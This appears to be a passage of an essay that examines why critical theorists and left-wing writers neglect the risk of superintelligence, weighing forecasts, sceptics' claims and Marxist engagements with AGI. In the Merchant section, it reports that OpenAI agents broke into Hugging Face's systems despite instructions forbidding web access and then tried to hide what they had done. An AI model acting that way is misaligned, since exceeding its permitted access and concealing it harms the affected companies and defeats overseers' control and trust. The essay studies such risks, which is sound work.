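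One reply is that people can imagine enormous losses on the other side too. A world authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might become a permanent tyranny. When both chances are tiny and nobody has evidence about which is larger, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either course. Another reply is that it is reasonable to find a threat less believable as it grows. A stranger is much less likely to be able to kill a billion people than to kill one, so a threat to more people need not be more worth heeding. Neither reply fully solves the puzzle, but a government can follow a cruder rule and act only on possibilities for which it has some evidence.

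The Pascal's mugging objection is a serious problem for longtermists, who give great moral weight to the vast number of people who might live in the far future. It is much less of a problem for someone who counts only people alive today and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Homeowners reasonably insure against fire even though the chance of one in a given year is well under 1%.

Bareis and Ackerl have a different worry about numbers. They argue that when someone claims a measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage, the number carries an implicit demand to act. This is true of some numbers, but others are reasons not to act. In the first example, with an estimate of 1%, the government should not prepare. The statement that a disaster "cannot be ruled out" never gives anyone a reason not to prepare. A reader who shares Nordmann's worry about the missing "if" should therefore prefer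 an estimate, as long as whoever offers it explains where it came from.

### Critics who forecast

Many critics of AI do make forecasts. In autumn 2025 n+1, a left-wing American literary magazine, published an essay by its editors that also appeared in Truthdig as *Large Language Muddle*. The essay attacks the industry's story that AI is inevitable and insists that "marketing is not destiny". It then predicts that the AI bubble "will burst" and that the technology's improvement "will stall".

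Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* points out that this came only weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released three markedly better models. It describes the essay as a call to non-action, which is unfair, because the editors urged magazines to refuse machine-written work, teachers to bring back in-class exams, and writers to seek protections like those Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023. These proposals would make sense whether or not AI stalled. But readers who believed the forecast had little reason to ask what more capable systems might do.

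Many people shared the editors' view, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them that summer. Karpf wrote in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that change seemed to be slowing. Storm, an economist, argued that large language models had peaked and that building more data centres would bring AGI no closer. Both based their views on what they saw of the products, and neither was writing as a critical theorist.

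El Louadi reported in November 2025 that annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Some of the apparent slowdown arises because scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points. A rise from 90% to 93.6% removes 36% of the remaining errors, slightly more than the 32% removed by a rise from 50% to 66.1%.

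El Louadi also wrote that human researchers, not models, had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. This became less reassuring in September 2026, when Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not show a runaway process. El Louadi's paper also contains an explicit forecast. Although it calls the danger of misaligned superintelligence a distraction, one of its tables places that danger only "5-10+ years" away.

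The most recent example is Portella's essay *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, published in the art journal e-flux in June 2026. Portella wrote that the industry's whole strategy faced diminishing returns, that GPT-5 was a "dud", and that AI models cannot reason in any meaningful sense. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the help of AI.

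Portella could answer that producing such a proof is still not reasoning in any meaningful sense. But a machine that cannot reason can still solve problems that defeated generations of mathematicians, and its inability to reason gives no grounds for expecting progress to stall. The linguist Emily Bender faces a similar difficulty. She argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning, and Transformer traces much of the left's view of AI to this argument. As Transformer notes, no improvement in performance could count against her claim. For the same reason, nobody can use it to predict performance.

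A better defence of the sceptics is that mathematics is unusual. Computers can check formal proofs, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems whose answers are marked reliably. Success there may not carry over to work whose results take years to judge, such as running a hospital. But anyone who argues this is still forecasting uneven progress rather than a stall.

The sceptics' financial forecast is still unresolved. Marcus, in *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, wrote that 2026 would likely be the year "it all falls apart". It had not by early December, and in November Anthropic had made the largest initial public offering on record. But share prices can collapse quickly, and OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months. A crash would not show that the technology had stalled. The internet kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000. Portella separates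 the financial question from the technical one better than the editors of n+1 did, and expects companies to push AI into nearly every sector even if the models hardly improve.

### The forecasters' own record

Forecasters of advanced technology have often been wrong as well. In 2002 Richard Albright scored the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. He found that fewer than half of the forecasts had been good and timely, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had been. If "very likely" means roughly a four-in-five chance, Kahn and Wiener's confidence was about right for computing and communications but far too high for everything else.

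Albright attributed the greater accuracy of computing forecasts to steady, long-running trends in the underlying technology. This supports extending measured trends, such as the cost of computing power. It gives less support to forecasts of machines that rapidly redesign themselves, because there is no earlier trend to extend. Kahn and Wiener expected computers to match some distinctively human intellectual abilities by 2000, which was about twenty years too early unless chess counts as one of those abilities.

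Current forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, gave his estimates in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Several of the papers that Bareis and Ackerl reviewed cite a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

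| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
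| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Survey of 2016 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2061 |

The AI Futures Project's dates deserve some suspicion because they have moved so much. Before the update, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, and the group's main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, is new. But if the earlier dates were at least two years too late, the new ones could easily be just as much too early. The sceptics' forecast of a stall has failed its first test, but it is too soon to test the forecast of 2027.

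Waiting to see who is right is itself a choice, and even Erdil's numbers may be high enough to justify preparing. With the example's 2% threshold, a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion would justify preparation if at least one in ten such explosions led to a loss of control that the preparation would have prevented (20% × 10% = 2%). That threshold is based on invented figures, but people who disagree about dates by more than a decade could still agree on what to do this year.

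### What the record leaves out

Even if people had forecast well what machines can do, that would not show they can forecast what machines will do to society. Lazar gives several examples of writers who understood a technology's potential but got its effects wrong. Some expected the internet to trap people in political echo chambers, but the evidence proved much more mixed. Others expected AI-generated text and images to wreck democratic institutions, but such material had only a modest influence on the 2024 elections. Shoshana Zuboff wrote as if targeted advertising could control people like puppets, although research finds that it has little effect. Lazar thinks she gave too much credence to the companies selling the advertisements.

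Warnings about social effects are also harder to score. Researchers showed early on that software trained on past decisions would discriminate against minorities if companies used it carelessly. Lazar thinks the harm has so far been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, and he gives the researchers much of the credit because they exposed the problem and developed ways to reduce it. Someone who only compared the warning with the outcome would count it as a poor forecast, even if it helped reduce the harm.

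The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work. They do not show whether a more capable system would resist correction. Portella also predicts that institutions may hand control to automated systems that are neither conscious nor especially reliable. The proofs do not count against this prediction, because it could come true even if the models never improved again.

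## Other causes of the neglect, and critical theorists who engage

Karpf and Storm doubted AI's progress without drawing on critical theory, so people can evidently set advanced AI aside without holding the tradition's three commitments. Critical theorists may also have set it aside for other reasons and cited the commitments afterwards. Similarly, someone who is afraid of flying might say she takes the train to protect the climate. Her argument may be good, but it doesn't explain her choice if she would also refuse to board a plane that didn't pollute.

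### How machines dropped out of the theory

Critical theorists might ignore superintelligence because they ignore technology in general. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, report that technology mattered a great deal to the first generation of the Frankfurt School and then largely disappeared from the School's later work. They name two exceptions, Feenberg and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who includes technology in his account of why modern life keeps speeding up.

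Habermas made this neglect easier by separating technical control from communication. An engineer acts instrumentally when she picks the steel for a bridge, and her neighbours act communicatively when they discuss whether they want the bridge. Habermas assigned technology to instrumental action and considered it more or less neutral as long as it stayed there. A critic who accepts this division will focus on keeping the two kinds of action apart and has little reason to ask how any particular machine works.

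Delanty and Harris think social media have made it impossible to draw a border between technology and social life, because people now do much of their communication through technology. They also find Habermas inconsistent, because he treats technology as something outside social life yet says it can dominate people when technical solutions replace politics.

AI agents fit the division even less well. Companies build them as means to an end, but the agents work largely by writing, arguing and negotiating in ordinary language. If technology is by definition a way of controlling things, the theory also has no obvious place for a machine that nobody controls.

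Honneth's theory of recognition also drew attention away from technology, but for a different reason. In such a theory, machines matter only where they affect how people treat each other, as they often do. For example, a courier's standing with his employer may depend on a score in an app. Delanty and Harris object that Honneth ignored this, but they devote only a couple of sentences to him. A theorist of recognition could also ask how people would gain esteem if machines did all the work they are now esteemed for.

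The three commitments do not explain this change well. Habermas's heirs could neglect technology because he had treated it as largely neutral, which is nearly the opposite of the view that society shapes it. The first generation often wrote about technology, although Delanty and Harris read them as allowing that it had dynamics of its own. Sociologists of technology oppose determinism more explicitly than the Frankfurt School did, yet technology is their main subject.

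Distrust of forecasts is a more plausible cause of the neglect, since it applies specifically to future technologies. But in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, Habermas asked whether a person whose parents had designed her genes could still see herself as the author of her own life. Parents could not do this at the time, so he was discussing a technology before it existed, as he had in 1968.

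A general neglect of technology also explains only silence about AI risk, not open dismissal of it. Delanty and Harris discuss several writers who bring Frankfurt School themes to digital technology and are plainly still interested in it. One of them, Richard Seymour, is a British socialist who wrote a book about social media. In a social media post in September 2026, he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", according to Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Seymour's reason was that people in the industry had been saying such things for more than a decade as public relations. The post may not reflect his considered view, but it appeals to distrust of the industry and not to any theory of technology.

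### Disbelief and distrust

Many critics do not believe that language models can do much. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, and critics conclude that it only strings likely words together. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot". Transformer counts about 8,000 citations of their paper and quotes similar descriptions from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Gebru also founded DAIR, which links this view directly to critical research on AI.

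Transformer replies that prediction is more complex than it sounds. A model that has to predict millions of different texts may do best by representing what the texts are about, just as the easiest way to predict the next number in a worked sum is to add. Developers also train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than likely ones. Transformer compares the critics to people who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but doesn't show how much heat the gas traps.

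This disbelief is enough to explain the neglect among those who hold it, because a person who thinks AI is autocomplete will ignore superintelligence whether or not she thinks technology follows a fixed path. But the disbelief may come partly from the habit of suspicion. If AI can do very little, the large sums invested in it need another explanation, and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give one in the title of their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. A reader who already expects powerful people to spread convenient beliefs will find this explanation easier to accept.

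Employers can be replacing workers with AI even if AI cannot do the work, though Transformer calls these claims contradictory. An employer may believe the vendor's sales pitch, or may prefer bad work that costs almost nothing. Together, the claims imply that the harm comes from employers' misjudgement or greed, which gives critics a reason to study employers rather than the machines.

People have also learned from recent experience to distrust technology executives. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Transformer that the industry had spent about a decade fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which seem useless for producing anything. Phillips adds Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse and older false alarms, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. He grants that this record makes scepticism reasonable,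 but points out that a wolf does come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, gives a further reason for distrust. Executives say their technology might destroy the world, and then they build it. To people new to the subject, he says, this looks like either psychopathy or insincerity. Competition between firms is a third explanation, but it can reassure only people who know about it that the executives are honest.

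The movement of researchers to industry may have left academics as a group even more sceptical. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that those who expected rapid progress were more likely to leave universities, partly because companies have the computing power they need. Suppose a field has 50 researchers who expect rapid progress and 50 sceptics, and 60% of the optimists and 20% of the sceptics move to industry. Universities then have 20 optimists and 40 sceptics, while companies have 30 optimists and 10 sceptics. Nobody has changed their mind, but only a third of academics now expect rapid progress, compared with three quarters of people in industry. A philosopher who asks the computer scientists on her own campus will hear mostly doubts, and someone who asks only companies will be misled in the other direction.

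A historian who commented on the Transformer article offered a simpler explanation. In the historian's experience, humanities scholars care less about what AI can do than about its effect on education, because students now use it to avoid learning to write. Most critical theorists teach, so this could easily apply to them. Like most people, they would then be preoccupied with a present harm they see every week.

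### The left and critical theory

Most of this evidence concerns the left, a much larger group than critical theorists, and many of its members owe nothing to Adorno.

In the Transformer article of February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued that left-wing intellectuals dismiss AI and so leave the debate about it to the right. He thinks they ignore questions such as how treaties could slow a race to superintelligence and what form a universal basic income should take. He considers left-wing politicians more alert, which Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, attributes to their daily contact with worried voters. Kagan-Kans relies mainly on quotations from magazines, a podcast host and social media. These show that the dismissive view was fashionable, but he did not count how many people held it.

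The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls show Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often block data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He traced much of this to criticism from the left and suspected that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. Aftermath, a website that also rejected Kagan-Kans's argument, cites Merchant's view that most of the conversation serves as advertising for AI.

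Merchant and Kagan-Kans are mostly arguing about different things, and both could be right. Merchant shows that the left has influence over how companies use AI and where they build data centres. Kagan-Kans says that the left's intellectuals have not thought about systems much more capable than today's, and none of Merchant's examples concerns such systems. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with the left's critics.

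By the autumn of 2026, the charge of neglect no longer fitted the wider left well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. Liberals probably did not change their basic values in three years, so those values cannot have been much of an obstacle to concern about AI. But most American liberals do not hold critical theory's three commitments, and the poll does not show how people who do hold them view the risk.

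### A dismissal that rests on the commitments

Merchant himself is the best example of someone who seems to dismiss the risk of superintelligence because of his commitments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and worried readers asked Merchant whether AI was going to kill everyone. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, told them not to worry about that. He granted that the technology was sophisticated and did not call it autocomplete. He also granted that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, but wrote that they had done so because "people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to." He added that people could stop this form of AI if they wanted to.

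Merchant holds all three commitments. He thinks that people can change the course of technology and that those who build AI determine what it does, and he accuses the industry of "doom marketing". Two weeks later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he argued that the extinction narrative left Anthropic and OpenAI well placed to profit. But he also thinks that fear of extinction may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies.

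Merchant's explanation of the break-ins is doubtful. Phillips reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions not to access the web, and that they tried to hide what they had done. People built and launched the agents, but nobody directed them to do this. Merchant also assumes that people will still be able to direct much more capable systems, which is a forecast about machines and does not follow from his commitments.

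### Writers who keep the commitments and engage

Højme comes closest to the Frankfurt School among the writers who discuss superintelligence directly. Bostrom argued that nobody could write out all human values in computer code, so a superintelligence should learn them. He also thought that philosophers disagree so much about ethics that most of them must be wrong, and that people might therefore let the machine work out part of what they really want. They would review its answer before relying on it, to reduce the chance of a catastrophic error. Højme objects that this review brings back all the disagreements the machine was supposed to settle, and subjects the machine to the same fallible human judgement.

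This is a good objection to anyone who expects a superintelligence to end moral disagreement. It is weaker against the review, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree to reject a plan that would kill them.

Højme also asks whose survival Bostrom has in mind. He imagines that an asteroid will strike in six months and that a few spacecraft can carry people to safety, and he expects the rich and powerful to take most of the seats. They probably would, but the people left behind would have the strongest reason to want someone to deflect the asteroid. Højme's essay draws on the Frankfurt School's distrust of progress and of pictures of the future, and he ends by hoping for glimpses of what might come without "exact visions of the future". He discusses which goals a superintelligence should have, but says little about whether people could control it.

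Marxists outside the Frankfurt School have said more about what advanced AI would do. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff ask what AGI would mean for Marx's theory of value. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while a machine passes on the value that went into making it. They argue that a machine that could learn any job the way a person can might create value too, so capital might one day carry on without human workers. They think that AI on its present course will make people obsolete or turn them into enhanced wage workers, and that only a communist revolution could prevent this.

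Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues make a forecast as bleak as many from people who fear extinction, but it does not depend on a machine escaping control. People would lose their place because the economy no longer needed them, even if the machines always obeyed their owners. This conclusion resembles the last step of the risk argument, but they reach it by taking Marx's account of capital further than he did.

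Villarreal, a structural Marxist who writes for the magazine Cosmonaut, predicted in 2023 that machines as broadly capable as people could appear by 2040, and he stands by this in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026). That date is no earlier than Erdil's median date for full automation. Villarreal thinks that anything able to learn and use language is already intelligent, and therefore that language models lead directly to AGI. Bender also reasons from a theory of language but reaches the opposite conclusion.

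Villarreal accuses much of the left of what the scholar Leif Weatherby calls remainder humanism, the habit of defining as truly human whatever machines cannot yet do, which leaves a smaller remainder each time machines improve. Villarreal accepts that there is a financial bubble and that AI companies exaggerate. He also concedes that most of AI's recent mathematical results applied known methods in new places, but adds that machines could not do even this a year earlier.

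Jacobin has published writers on both sides. In its 2024 cover story, Lovely argued that the main conflict over AI was between companies seeking profit and everyone else, whether people worried about extinction or about present harms. Phillips thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous even if extinction is not especially plausible, and he wants trade unions and governments to confront the dangers together. A week later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) answered that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, because AI is already doing serious damage. It blamed exaggerated claims about AI for encouraging people to use it in war and health care before it was ready. A 2026 volume from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a social democratic think tank, is more cautious and allows that AGI cannot be ruled out.

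| Writer | Whether technology follows a fixed path | What shapes AI or its effects | Pictures of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Højme | No; steady progress towards a posthuman condition is a myth | Not discussed | Refuses exact visions |
| Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff | No; a revolution could change its course | Capital | Offer a bleak forecast of their own |
| Lovely | No; people can refuse a technology | Companies seeking profit | Takes warnings seriously but distrusts the companies |
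| Phillips | No; unions and governments can act | Industry, unions and governments | Accepts that hype exists and asks for evidence |
| Villarreal | Expects present methods to lead to AGI | Class struggle over the results | Gives a date but distrusts many company claims |

### What these exceptions can prove

These writers show that someone can consistently hold the commitments and take superintelligence seriously. One example is enough to prove this, and Lovely seems to be one. But the commitments could still make neglect more likely. Merchant's reply to his readers suggests how this might happen, since the commitments gave him a ready reason not to worry even after he had accepted that the machines were sophisticated.

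Nobody seems to have measured the effect by comparing scholars who hold these commitments with similar scholars who don't. Suppose 3% of those who hold them write about superintelligence. If 3% of the other group do too, the commitments probably make no difference, but if 12% do, they may matter a great deal.

Of the critical theorists who do engage with superintelligence, only Højme works mainly with Adorno and Horkheimer, and he says the least about what the machines would do. Dyer-Witheford, his colleagues and Villarreal say much more, and they all start from Marx's questions about labour and capital. Those questions became less central to critical theory after Habermas, until Fraser returned to them. Perhaps whether a critic engages with superintelligence depends more on their view of capitalism than on their view of technological determinism, but with so few works this is only a guess.

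The next few years should provide better evidence, because the proofs of 2026 have made disbelief in the models' abilities much harder to maintain. If disbelief was the main cause of the neglect, critical theorists will probably start writing about superintelligence, though peer review may delay their articles by a year or more. If the commitments were the main cause, more critics will probably do as Merchant did and accept that the machines are capable while denying that anyone needs to worry about losing control of them.
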